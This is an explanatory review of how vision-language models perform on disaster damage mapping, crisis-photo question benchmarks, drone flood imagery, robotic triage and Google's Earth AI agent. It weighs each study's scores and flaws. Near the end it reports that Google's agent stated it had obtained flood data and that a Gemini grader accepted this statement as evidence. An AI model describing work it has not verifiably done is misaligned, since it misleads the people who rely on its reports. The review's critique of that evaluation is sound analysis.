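If the image is 512 pixels wide and each pixel covers half a metre, the grid spans 256 metres and each cell is about 26 centimetres wide. The list then decodes as follows.

| Text | Distance from top | Distance from left | Size on the ground | Damage grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112,640,158,701,0 | 29 m | 164 m | 12 × 16 m | No damage |
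| 120,718,171,770,3 | 31 m | 184 m | 13 × 13 m | Destroyed |
| 598,240,660,322,1 | 153 m | 61 m | 16 × 21 m | Minor damage |

The first two buildings are neighbours, about four metres apart, and only one of them is still standing.

Each building takes up to 19 tokens, counting every digit, comma and bracket as one token. A list of 200 buildings can therefore take about 3,800 tokens. That was the longest list that fitted in memory during training, so Dietrich and colleagues cut each 1,024-pixel-wide xBD image into four patches. The average xBD image has only about 39 buildings, so the limit matters mainly in densely built areas.

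Special tokens for coordinates would have made the lists shorter, but the researchers kept ordinary digits because Gemma had already learned to write coordinates that way. But training treats digits like any other text, so the penalty for a wrong digit doesn't depend on how far it moves the box. Writing 118 instead of 718 is penalized about as much as writing 717, though the first mistake would stretch the destroyed house to 167 metres wide on the map. GeBDA also bases each number on everything it has written so far, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the list.

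### Scores on optical and radar images

Dietrich and colleagues trained three copies of GeBDA, one on xBD, one on BRIGHT and one on both datasets. BRIGHT pairs an optical image from before each disaster with a radar image from after it, and has three damage grades (intact, damaged and destroyed).

The GeBDA evaluation scored location and damage separately. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. This is a strict test for small buildings. A box of the right size that is one metre too low and one metre too far right would pass for a house 15 metres square but fail for a shelter 5 metres square.

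The damage score covers only buildings with a correct box, so a destroyed house that GeBDA misses does not lower it. The overall damage score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for each grade. All figures in the table are F1 scores out of 100.

| | xBD, trained on xBD | xBD, trained on both | BRIGHT, trained on BRIGHT | BRIGHT, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72.6 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
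| Damage, overall | 76.6 | 75.9 | 49.0 | 60.1 |
| Intact | 95.7 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| Minor damage | 61.3 | 59.6 | | |
| Major damage | 72.8 | 74.4 | | |
| Damaged (one grade in BRIGHT) | | | 35.7 | 39.1 |
| Destroyed | 85.6 | 83.8 | 44.1 | 70.9 |

On optical images, GeBDA graded intact and destroyed buildings well and had the most trouble with minor damage, as human analysts do. A relief agency would need buildings to be both located and graded correctly, so the two scores have to be combined. If recall is close to F1 in both steps, and destroyed houses are as easy to find as others, GeBDA would map about 62% of xBD's destroyed houses with the correct box and grade.

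Dietrich and colleagues think the location score is too harsh, because building edges can be ambiguous and GeBDA sometimes splits a large building into several boxes. They also report that its building counts closely followed the true counts, a clear advance on the general VLMs in the previous section. But the total count can be right even when the boxes are wrong, because false boxes can offset missed buildings.

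Training on both datasets raised the damage score on BRIGHT by 11 points, mostly because GeBDA got better at recognising destroyed buildings. The researchers suggest that the optical pairs taught it general patterns, such as that damage tends to occur in clusters, and helped it use the pre-disaster optical image. If so, part of the gain came from better guesses about which neighbourhoods were damaged, rather than from better reading of the radar images.

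### Comparison with dedicated damage models

Most dedicated damage models label pixels, so Dietrich and colleagues filled in GeBDA's boxes and scored the result pixel by pixel. This puts boxes at a disadvantage because few buildings are perfect upright rectangles. To measure that disadvantage, they also scored the true bounding boxes against the true outlines.

| Method | xBD, location | xBD, damage | BRIGHT, location | BRIGHT, damage |
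|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 83.5 | 66.5 | 88.7 | 70.9 |
| ChangeOS | 87.0 | 71.3 | 90.1 | 70.2 |
| ChangeMamba | 87.9 | 73.6 | 91.1 | 73.4 |
| GeBDA | 78.3 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 51.6 |
| True boxes | 82.6 | 99.5 | 83.8 | 98.1 |

On xBD, GeBDA's damage score is about one point below ChangeMamba's and one point above ChangeOS's. The researchers took the other models' scores from an earlier review instead of rerunning the models, so differences this small mean little. It is still a good result for a general model with no component designed for mapping. On BRIGHT, GeBDA is about 19 to 22 points behind all three dedicated models. This comparison is less exact because GeBDA used only part of the dataset, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

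Pixel scores may overstate the accuracy of the dedicated models in one respect, because a map can have most of its pixels right and still merge adjoining houses into one. In *Beyond Static Semantics*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) split ChangeMamba's xBD maps into separate buildings and measured average precision, which requires a correct outline and damage grade for each building. ChangeMamba scored 10.7 out of 100, while Mask R-CNN, an older network that outlines objects one by one, scored 28.6. GeBDA has no score on this measure. Merged buildings are less of a problem for agencies that can lay building footprints over the map.

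### What the errors would do to a relief map

In very dense patches, GeBDA sometimes gets stuck in a loop and writes clusters of tiny boxes where there are no buildings. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that the limit of 200 buildings in training causes this. Other VLMs have similar trouble with crowded images. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) describes models that repeat almost the same box many times or draw one large box around several objects.

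A crowded settlement could easily exceed the limit of 200 buildings in a patch 256 metres wide, which is one for every 330 square metres, including streets. With one shelter for every 100 square metres, the same patch would contain about 650. If GeBDA got stuck repeating grade 3, it would add destroyed shelters that never existed, and an agency might send supplies for families who do not live there. Real shelters could also be missing if the list ended before GeBDA reached them. Patches half as wide would hold about 160 shelters each, but would need four times as many runs. Comparing the number of buildings GeBDA lists with the number of footprints on an existing map would catch the worst cases.

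GeBDA also sometimes gives every building in a mixed patch the same grade. The researchers detected this with Shannon entropy, which measures how mixed a set is. With the grades reduced to damaged and intact, and *p* as the share of damaged buildings,

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy H is 1 when half the buildings in a patch are damaged and 0 when all or none of them are. GeBDA's predictions had an entropy of about 0 in some patches that contained both damaged and undamaged buildings.

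Suppose 15 of the 60 shelters in a patch have collapsed. If GeBDA grades all 60 as intact, the patch drops to the bottom of the priority list, and if it grades all 60 as destroyed, the patch appears four times as badly hit as it is. In either case, a team couldn't use the map to find the 15 families who lost their homes.

Dedicated damage models make a related mistake. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* tested nine of them on xBD, and each missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. For seven of the models, the researchers also pasted intact buildings, with their pixels unchanged, among heavily damaged ones. In disasters other than floods, the models then classified 73–87% of these intact buildings as damaged. GeBDA may also be influenced by the grades it has already written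 for neighbouring buildings, but nobody has yet run the pasting test on it.

GeBDA's third weakness is its poor performance on radar images. Dietrich and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder, which was trained on ordinary colour images and which they left unchanged during fine-tuning. The F1 for damaged buildings was only 36 to 39, so an agency could not tell from a radar-based GeBDA map which standing houses need repair.

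Radar is hard for dedicated damage models too. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used BRIGHT. The best average precision was 0.513 out of 1 on disasters that were also in the training data and 0.182 on two held-out events.

### The Maui test

The xBD and BRIGHT benchmarks also use the same disasters for training and testing, though the images show different places. An agency therefore cannot use GeBDA's scores to predict how well the model will work in a new disaster.

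Dietrich and colleagues tested GeBDA on one new disaster, the August 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii. They ran it on images from March and November 2023, reduced its damage grades to intact and damaged, and compared the result with the official assessment by the US agency FEMA. They judged by eye that the two maps agreed well, but reported no recall or precision.

A wildfire that burns whole neighbourhoods is also an easy test, because a model that gave every building in a patch the same grade could still produce a map that looked roughly right. Scattered earthquake damage would have better tested whether GeBDA can grade buildings individually. The later image was cloud-free but taken about three months after the fire, so the test does not show how GeBDA would perform on the images available in the first days.

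### Systems that find the buildings separately

Many of GeBDA's problems come from having to find buildings and grade their damage in a single list. Hybrid systems separate the two tasks. In *TEOChat* (2024), some training questions give a building's bounding box and ask how severe the damage is. The model could also find buildings itself, but according to Dietrich and colleagues it was far less accurate at this than dedicated models. An agency with good building footprints could take the boxes from its own map.

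*Integrating segmentation and vision-language model for automated and interpretable building damage assessment* (2026) introduces BDAChat, which outlines each building with a modified version of Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects. It then pairs the views from before and after the disaster, and a fine-tuned VLM grades the damage and explains the grade. The case studies were Hurricane Ian and the fire in Lahaina, Maui. Shakya and colleagues divided the work similarly in their jury study, using a detector called YOLOv11 and VLMs without fine-tuning.

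A VLM that receives one building at a time cannot fill a street with false boxes or copy a damage grade from earlier in its own list. But it never sees buildings the detector missed, and it must give 20,000 separate answers for a town of 20,000 buildings. Errors can also spread. Gupta, Huang and colleagues warn that one mistake about a building can affect the answers to several questions in SIREN, which joins a detector to small classifiers instead of a VLM.

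The size of the cut-out also matters. Shakya and colleagues added a 30% margin around each building to avoid cutting off its edges. A narrower margin keeps more of the neighbouring buildings out of the image but also removes useful evidence. *Neighbourhood shortcuts* measured this trade-off with a dedicated model. With only the building and a four-pixel rim as input, the model's average F1 across the damage grades fell from 0.785 to 0.744. But when the researchers moved damaged buildings among intact ones, it still recognised 90–91% of them, compared with 11–23% for the seven existing models.

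*DisasterNexus* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence for dividing the work. Its system uses a VLM to answer questions and a separate high-resolution image encoder to draw damaged areas. The encoder branch proposes 32 areas, and the VLM helps select the one that best fits the user's request. The paper compares this system with a version trained on the same data that used the VLM's own image features to draw the areas. The separate branch increased overlap with the correct areas by 12.7 percentage points, while accuracy on short questions hardly changed. The overlap was still only 49%, so the outlines were rough.

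GeoVision Labeler, from Microsoft, classifies whole pieces of an image rather than locating individual buildings. A VLM describes each piece in words, and a language model uses the description to choose a category. Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVision Labeler*, report 93.2% accuracy in sorting 531 pieces by whether they contain buildings, but at best 71% in sorting pieces into 21 types of land use. Neither task involves damage. Robinson and colleagues describe GeoVision Labeler as early work towards adding VLMs to HASTE.

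Language can also guide a dedicated damage model that produces no text. Yin and colleagues built a system that detects each building and compares its appearance with several written descriptions of each damage grade. Its average precision was 33.4 on xBD and 33.5 on BRIGHT, about two points higher on each than the same system without text. These figures are not comparable with GeBDA's F1 scores. But Yin and colleagues used a separate encoder for radar images, and their similar results on the two datasets are consistent with the explanation that GeBDA's unchanged encoder limited its performance on radar images.

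Replacing the descriptions with random vectors removed the whole gain on BRIGHT and about 70% of it on xBD, so the wording itself seems to help a little.

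## Tests on photographs and drone images from disaster areas

Street-level photographs can show what satellite images miss, such as blocked doorways and people waiting for help. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for these photographs and for drone images. The systems in this section are VLMs unless noted otherwise, and the evidence comes from research rather than relief operations.

### DisasterVQA

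*DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026) tests seven VLMs on 4,405 questions about 1,395 images. The images are mostly social-media photographs from three older collections, and about 70% of them show earthquakes, floods or hurricanes. Two annotators selected complicated scenes that clearly showed a disaster.

GPT-4o then drafted nine questions for each image: three yes/no, three multiple-choice and three open. The set lost 231 images at this stage, partly because of sensitive content. If the lost images were the most graphic ones, the benchmark has too few scenes of people who are hurt.

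Two annotators removed trivial questions, corrected GPT-4o's wrong answers and added questions of their own. Two senior researchers made the final selection, about a third the size of the draft. GPT-4o also sorted the questions into 12 categories, drawing on frameworks that FEMA and OCHA use to describe what responders need to know.

The answer key records what people saw in the same photograph. If a question asks whether a fire engine could use a road, the key records whether the road looked passable to them. Nobody checked the key against conditions on the ground.

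GPT-4.1-mini did best of the seven models, answering 91% of yes/no questions and 83% of open questions correctly, with an F1 score of 0.85 on multiple-choice questions. The lowest scores on the three question types were 86%, 70% and 0.74. GPT-4o graded the open answers, and people who checked 196 of its grades agreed with 99.5% of them. All seven models came out between July 2024 and April 2025, and most are small, so stronger models from 2026 might do better.

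The yes/no score is weaker evidence of a model's ability if most of the right answers are "yes". The first 100 questions in the published *DisasterVQA* file include 42 yes/no questions, and the right answer to 34 of them is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 81% on them. Nearly all 42 concern landslides, on which GPT-4.1-mini scored 86%. The proportion of "yes" answers may be different in the rest of the file.

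### Which questions were hard

The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's scores for each category of information, out of 100.

| Information needed | Yes/no, accuracy | Multiple choice, F1 | Open, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and surroundings | 100 | 91 | 92 |
| Debris clearance | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Damage to buildings and infrastructure | 96 | 79 | 89 |
| Search and rescue | 96 | 81 | 50 |
| Hazard type and severity | 93 | 96 | 94 |
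| Firefighting | 93 | 89 | |
| People and property exposed | 91 | 82 | 68 |
| Other useful information | 89 | 83 | 79 |
| Utilities | 86 | 79 | 84 |
| Access | 84 | 78 | 98 |
| Movement restrictions | 83 | 87 | 100 |
| Flood water | 83 | 64 | 71 |

Some of these figures are based on very few questions. Every model scored 0, 50 or 100 on the open questions about search and rescue, which suggests that there were only two of them.

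Access is the category that matters most to a logistics officer. GPT-4.1-mini scored 98% on open questions about access but 84% on yes/no questions, where the other models scored 72–82%. The open questions tend to be easier. One asks what kind of debris is blocking a road, and "rocks", "boulders" and several other answers count as correct. The yes/no questions ask whether vehicles can get through, which requires judging width, depth and the state of the surface.

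Models also noticed damage more reliably than they identified what was damaged. Among open-question categories with a reasonable number of questions, models did worst on people and property exposed, which includes counting. Counting was also a weakness in the satellite results.

GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on open questions varied by type of disaster, from 73% for floods to 94% for landslides. It answered every yes/no question about wildfires correctly. It was the best of the seven models overall, but it came last on yes/no questions about floods (86%) and storms (85%). An organization that responds mainly to floods could therefore choose the wrong model if it looked only at the overall score.

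Al-Mohannadi and colleagues also examined individual mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both answered that no vehicle was under water in a photograph that clearly showed one. Models misjudged water levels on a gauge and underestimated how many lanes a landslide had blocked. Some selected several answers that could not all be true.

Other mistakes made a scene sound worse than it was. GPT-4o-mini and Pixtral-12B described a fire dancer as being on fire. Mistral-Small-3.1 described a calm, flooded forest as the aftermath of a wildfire, an error that could lead responders to send the wrong kind of help.

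### How far the regional comparison can carry

Al-Mohannadi and colleagues report scores for seven regions. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's scores and the range across all seven models, again out of 100.

| Region | Yes/no, GPT-4.1-mini | Yes/no, all models | Multiple choice, GPT-4.1-mini | Multiple choice, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 80 | 80–100 | 96 | 83–96 |
| Europe | 95 | 88–95 | 92 | 78–92 |
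| Middle East | 83 | 78–96 | 72 | 60–72 |
| North America | 90 | 81–90 | 80 | 70–80 |
| South America | 90 | 80–90 | 92 | 75–92 |
| South Asia | 93 | 88–93 | 84 | 73–84 |
| Southeast Asia | 100 | 75–100 | 97 | 79–97 |

GPT-4.1-mini's yes/no score is lowest for Africa, but its multiple-choice score there is almost its highest, probably because there are very few questions for Africa. Every model scored either 80% or 100% on the yes/no questions for Africa, which is consistent with there being only five. If so, GPT-4.1-mini got one wrong.

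The scores for other regions are also consistent with small numbers of yes/no questions, about 16 for Southeast Asia, 23 for the Middle East and 40 for Europe. With 19 of 23 answers correct, GPT-4.1-mini's true accuracy in the Middle East could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 93%, a range that includes its overall score of 91%.

The multiple-choice result for the Middle East deserves more attention because all seven models scored lowest there. But they all answered the same questions, so a few badly worded or unusually difficult ones would have lowered every score.

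Nearly half the images, 682 of 1,395, have no known location, so the regional comparison excludes them. The researchers inferred the location of the others largely from the disaster shown. Region is therefore confounded with disaster type, and one region's score may mainly reflect a single earthquake or flood. Flood water is the hardest multiple-choice category, so a region with many flood photographs would score lower even if the models read its streets and buildings well.

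The regional results for open questions are unusable. The chart has scores for only six of the seven regions. According to the text, several models had perfect scores in both South and Southeast Asia, but only one row of the chart shows this.

DisasterVQA cannot show whether VLMs read photographs less accurately in places poorly represented in their training data. A fairer test would compare accuracy across regions for the same kind of disaster and question, with at least a few hundred questions per region. It would also need photographs from places where few people post them, because social-media collections over-represent cities with good internet connections.

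### False alarms on ordinary photographs

An organization that monitors social media will see far more irrelevant pictures than useful ones, but DisasterVQA has only 12 photographs that do not show a disaster, with 21 questions about them. For these, the researchers chose scenes that resemble disasters, such as fireworks.

GPT-4.1-mini made no mistakes on these photographs. Judging by the seven models' scores, 17 of the 21 questions were probably yes/no. With no errors in 17 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level.

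Suppose 10,000 photographs arrive and 500 of them show damage. If a model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will have 95 false alarms to check. If it wrongly flags 16%, they will have 1,520, about three times the number of real cases. A benchmark would need hundreds of photographs without damage to distinguish these two error rates.

*Seeing the Storm* (2025) uses Gemini 1.5 Flash for this sorting, to pick out relevant disaster videos on X. Neither this sorting nor DisasterVQA establishes whether a picture really comes from the disaster in question, a problem covered in the next section.

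### Adding the text of a post

Some images are hard to interpret without the text posted with them. For example, a weather radar screenshot or a photograph of an evacuation notice may show no damage. But the text can be wrong or describe something outside the picture.

In *When Social Media Images Need Words*, Hughes and Bao (2026) had three models caption each image in 204 pairs of images and posts, once from the image alone and once with the post's text. With the text, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL were more accurate, mainly because they misidentified fewer things and mistook the type of scene less often. The text also sometimes led them to add more details that the image did not support. The third model, an older captioning system called BLIP, often just repeated the post.

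The study's abstract gives the direction of both effects but no figures, so readers can't tell from it how many new errors an organization would accept for each one corrected. The new errors may also be harder to catch. For example, a post might say that people are trapped under a bridge, while the photograph shows a damaged bridge with nobody in sight. A caption that mentioned trapped people would make the unverified claim look as if it came from the photograph. An organization could keep the two kinds of evidence separate by first asking for a caption based on the image alone, then comparing it with the post.

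Turning an image into words can also lose information. Yang and Zou (2025), in *Perceiving Multidimensional Disaster Damages from Street-View Images Using Visual-Language Models*, studied street-view images from Horseshoe Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Milton. They had GPT-4o-mini describe the damage, then tested trained classifiers, rather than VLMs that answer in text, on grading its severity from the images, the descriptions or both.

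The best image-only classifier was right 75.7% of the time. A classifier that read only GPT-4o-mini's descriptions was right 65.1% of the time, and one that read descriptions by people was right 65.7% of the time. Combining images and descriptions gave 74.5%, no better than the images alone. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions were about as useful for this purpose as human ones, but both left out things that mattered for the grade, so staff who receive a caption should also be able to open the photograph.

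### Flood questions on drone images

FloodNet, the 2021 benchmark, contains drone images of Fort Bend County, Texas, taken after Hurricane Harvey. Its questions cover whether roads and buildings are flooded, how many buildings there are and whether people need rescuing. Several recent studies have used it to test ways of prompting VLMs without further training. They include *ZeShot-VQA* (2025), which used no examples, and *Think First, Assign Next (ThiFAN-VQA)* (2025), which combined worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

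In *Instruct-ICL* (Zarbaft, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash first wrote instructions for answering a question, then used them to answer it from the image. In the version shown below, the model saw similar questions with their correct answers while writing the instructions. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Question | Zero-shot | With instructions written from examples |
|---|---|---|
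| Is the whole scene flooded? | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Does anyone need immediate rescue? | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Is the road flooded or passable? | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| Are the buildings flooded? | 83.5 | 92.6 |
| How dense is the housing? | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| How many buildings are there? | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| How many are flooded, or not flooded? | 24.1 | 28.8 |

The instructions helped with every kind of question, but the model still counted poorly. When it received the examples only at the answering stage, it did worse than zero-shot on three of the seven kinds of question.

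Some of the gain came from learning how FloodNet's annotators labelled images. One picture contains water, but the correct answer is "non-flooded" because the water has not reached streets or houses. The model learned this rule from examples that came from FloodNet itself and showed the same hurricane as the test images. An organization would have no such examples on the first day of a new flood, and examples from an older flood might help less.

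The rescue scores are consistent with a test of 176 questions, which would make the improvement only five extra correct answers. The answers used for marking reflect how severe the flooding looked to annotators, not whether anyone was trapped. Zarbaft and colleagues also do not say how many images called for rescue. If few did, a model that always answered "no" would also score well.

A model trained for the task can outperform a VLM. *LADI v2* (2025) compared a trained image classifier with an open-source and a commercial VLM on low-altitude disaster images. The classifier beat the open-source VLM in nearly all categories. It was competitive with the commercial VLM on the test images and broadly better than both on a separate validation set.

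### DisasterBench

*DisasterBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has questions about what a drone image shows, and also about what caused the disaster, what may happen next and what responders should do. It contains 5,330 images from disaster reports, news footage and video-sharing sites, and 29,300 multiple-choice questions, of which 3,000 are for testing.

The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 21 models tested and for DisasterVL, a small VLM that the researchers trained on the benchmark's other questions. The general models date from May 2024 to September 2025.

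| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DisasterVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk before a disaster | 66.7 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 40.4 | 56.1 | 50.9 |
| Identify the situation | 92.5 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 91.9 |
| Foresee knock-on hazards | 80.1 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Predict where the hazard will spread | 78.6 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 58.3 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
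| Analyse collapsed buildings | 74.6 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 53.9 | 40.8 | 51.5 |
| Assess losses | 87.1 | 87.1 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Identify the trigger | 84.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| Allocate emergency resources | 97.5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 92.4 | 85.7 |
| Summarise the chain of events | 90.1 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Overall | 84.8 | 84.2 | 79.9 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 72.6 |

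GPT-5 scored 97% on allocating resources but only 75% on collapsed buildings. Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small model, scored 70% on resources and only 24% on collapsed buildings. Deciding what to send ought to be harder than seeing what has collapsed, so models can probably guess some answers from the wording of the resource questions. For example, a person who reads that the scene is a flood can choose "boats" over "fire engines" without looking at the picture.

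Zhang and colleagues tested how much the images mattered by giving DisasterVL only the questions and answer options. Its overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 57.9%. They conclude that visual evidence is critical, but DisasterVL still answered more than half the questions correctly without the images. It had trained on more than 24,000 questions of the same kind, so it may have learned patterns in them. The researchers do not report this test for GPT-5 or break down the results by task, which would show whether the 97% depends on the image.

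The way the team chose its questions also affects the scores. It kept a question only if several strong VLMs, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same answer. Two people with a disaster-response background then reviewed the material, and the team revised or discarded about 17% of the generated items. Requiring the models to agree removes ambiguous questions, but it probably also removes difficult ones, and it favours the models used for the check, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first and second.

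### What the tests say about triage

Triage means deciding who or what comes first, but none of these three benchmarks requires a model to rank a list of places. Even DisasterBench's resource questions concern one image at a time, and DisasterInsight's response-priority task used satellite images.

High accuracy on single images does not guarantee a useful ranking. If few pictures show people who need rescuing, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they can on damage maps of lightly hit areas. Because each flagged picture gets only a yes, a rescue crew also couldn't tell which place is most urgent.

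No study found so far has had a VLM rank places, buildings or people by urgency from images of a real disaster and then compared the ranking with what was found on the ground. A direct test would use a past disaster in which inspectors recorded the damage. For example, if there were 200 villages and enough teams to visit 20, the model would pick 20 villages, and researchers would count how many of them were among the 20 worst hit.

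The closest work on buildings grades damage instead of ranking it. In *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi-view Ground-level Imagery*, Esparza, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on two samples of 500 from the January 2025 Eaton and Palisades fires in California. They checked the models' grades against field truth from the state's damage inspection records. The models struggled to recognise intermediate damage from a front view alone, but results improved greatly with several views of the same house. Simple prompts did about as well as elaborate ones.

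A team could apply the lesson about extra views immediately by photographing every side of a house. It is less clear how much work the model would save, since inspectors may already have visited each house to take the photographs. The study also concerns California wildfires, which left many houses either destroyed or untouched. For comparison, Esparza and colleagues cite a dedicated damage model that other researchers trained on about 18,000 photographs from earlier California fires. Its F1 score was 0.99 for destroyed homes and 0.95 for undamaged ones, but 0.73 for lightly damaged ones.

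They also report that FEMA uses AI on aerial images mainly to decide where to send its assessors first, leaving the assessment to people. This limits the harm from a mistake as long as someone eventually visits the places ranked last.

The best evidence on injured people comes from staged accidents. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of drones and ground robots built for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The drones find casualties, and the ground robots drive up to them, measure their breathing and pulse, and photograph them. A VLM small enough to run on the robot answers yes/no questions such as whether the torso is injured. The researchers trained it on about 500 casualties, using material from DARPA and their own pictures of actors and dummies made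 up to look injured.

The table compares the VLM with two other image-analysis methods on the researchers' validation images, in percent.

| What the system had to judge | VLM | Trained image classifier | Injury detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 47.8 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| Alertness, from the eyes | 80.6 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Head injury | 79.1 | 69.1 | 83.5 |
| Torso injury | 74.6 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
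| Leg injury | 64.2 | 35.6 | 48.2 |
| Arm injury | 68.7 | 55.3 | 54.0 |

The VLM was the best method for four of the six judgements. But on severe bleeding, which can kill within minutes, no method did noticeably better than chance. Hughes and colleagues used the trained classifier for bleeding in the second year of the competition because it had the highest score, at only 50.5%. A larger VLM might do better, but it would have to run on the robot or depend on a working connection. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) suggests a more modest role for VLMs, reducing the load on drone operators.

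Even a model that reads every image correctly can produce a bad ranking if the images were taken at the wrong time. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) points out that emergency calls usually peak while flood water is rising, whereas aircraft and satellites often take their pictures hours or days later, when the water is going down. A street where people needed boats on Monday may look only muddy by Wednesday, so a model that ranks streets using only Wednesday's pictures could put it near the bottom of the list.

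## Assistants that describe crisis images: PromptAid Vision, Google Earth AI and Grok

Unlike researchers running a benchmark, someone who asks an assistant about a new crisis image has no answer key and has to judge the answer from whatever the assistant shows. PromptAid Vision, a research prototype, gives an expert a VLM's description of an uploaded image. Google Earth AI's agent plans an analysis and runs specialised tools to carry it out. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, replies to anyone who asks about a picture.

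### PromptAid Vision

*PromptAid Vision* (Wu, 2026) describes a website where experts upload crisis maps and drone images. A commercial VLM returns a description, an analysis and recommended actions. The expert can correct the text and score it for accuracy, context and usability. The site stores each image with its corrected text so that researchers can later fine-tune a model on the pairs.

Wu's conference abstract lists public deployment as a next step. It reports no ratings and no use in a live response, so there is no published evidence yet that the descriptions are accurate or save time. Wu is affiliated with University College London, and the abstract does not name the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC) or any other aid agency as a partner.

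Separate scores are sensible because a clearly written summary can name the wrong district. But the experts check the text against the image, not against conditions on the ground. With a crisis map, the VLM mostly has to read labels, colours and a legend, and it can describe the map perfectly while repeating the mapmakers' mistakes.

An expert correcting a fluent draft may leave a plausible mistake in place, and fine-tuning would then teach the model that mistake. Having some experts describe the image before they see the draft would show how often this happens.

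### How Google's agent answers a crisis query

*Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google models for images, population and weather, and an agent that combines them. The agent runs on Gemini, Google's general VLM, and breaks a question into tasks, which it passes to tools that fetch flood forecasts, census figures, map data or satellite images.

Separate models analyze the images. One only measures how well an image matches a phrase, much as CLIP does. Google calls it a VLM, but it is not one in the sense used here because it does not produce text. Another model finds objects that the user describes in words.

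One test query concerned the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Maui. The agent had to examine satellite images taken after the fire, find the damaged areas and list the schools and grocery stores in them. Given the query, the scoring rules and the available tools, the analysis would run like this:

1. A location tool turns "Lahaina" into an outline on the map.
2. The agent fetches the earliest suitable images of that area, divided into tiles.
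3. The image model classifies each tile as damaged or undamaged.
4. A map service supplies the locations of schools and grocery stores.
5. Software works out which of them lie inside damaged tiles.
6. Gemini writes the answer, including how many tiles it analysed and what share showed damage.

Only the third step involves reading an image, but a mistake there affects the steps after it. If the model wrongly flags a tile, any school inside it goes on the list. Even in a correctly flagged tile, a school may still be standing, because the label applies to the whole tile.

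Bell and colleagues ran the query ten times. The agent averaged 0.84 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search, Google Maps and code but no specialised image tools, averaged 0.40. The agent followed the same reasoning each time, but its list of schools and stores changed whenever the image model flagged different tiles.

The score barely reflects this instability, because the rules mainly covered the method. An answer had to name more than one school and one store, but not all of them, and no rule compared the list with damage records. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether the agent analysed images or summarised news reports, especially after a famous disaster.

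### What Google's evaluations measured

In response to one flood query about Alaska, the agent named three zip codes at risk, gave income and age figures for each, and listed its steps and data sources. It got full marks in eight of ten runs and zero in the other two, for an average of 0.80.

Readers can use the source list to check the figures, but the figures can still be wrong. The answer dates its household incomes to 2023 but links to a 2019 census table. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded the answers, still gave it full marks. Gemini also accepted the agent's statement that it had obtained flood data as evidence that the agent had done so.

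*Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter evaluation. A Gemini model read the record of the agent's tool calls and gave no credit for work that the agent only described. It compared the agent's work with a merged version of the analysis plans that three geospatial experts had independently written for each query. The table shows the scores, out of 100, on 35 crisis queries.

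| Set-up, all with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 |
| With web search, Google Maps and offline code | 1.0 |
| With the agent's tools, but no planning stage or guidance | 45.6 |
| Full agent | 66.0 |

The model alone scored zero because the test was designed to give no credit for answers from memory. Planning and guidance helped because they steered the agent towards data. Without them, a third of the runs began with web search alone, and most of those never did any geospatial analysis. With an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning and guidance made almost no difference. Across all 76 test queries, the full agent with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 20 cents per query in model fees.

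The grader was told not to judge whether the final numbers were correct, so the score of 66 is not the percentage of answers that were right. An answer could earn full marks and still put the wrong district first. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the output a first draft for experts to review. They also excluded queries that needed unavailable data, although missing data is a routine problem in a disaster.

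The test provides even less evidence of how well the agent reads damage from images. The full agent loaded its dedicated imagery tools on only 3% of the test queries, although it also processed satellite data through Google Earth Engine, a general analysis platform. The tool that searches high-resolution images by phrase covers only the United States. Google's dedicated damage model, which the UN uses, is not among the agent's listed tools.

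### A radar query from Pakistan

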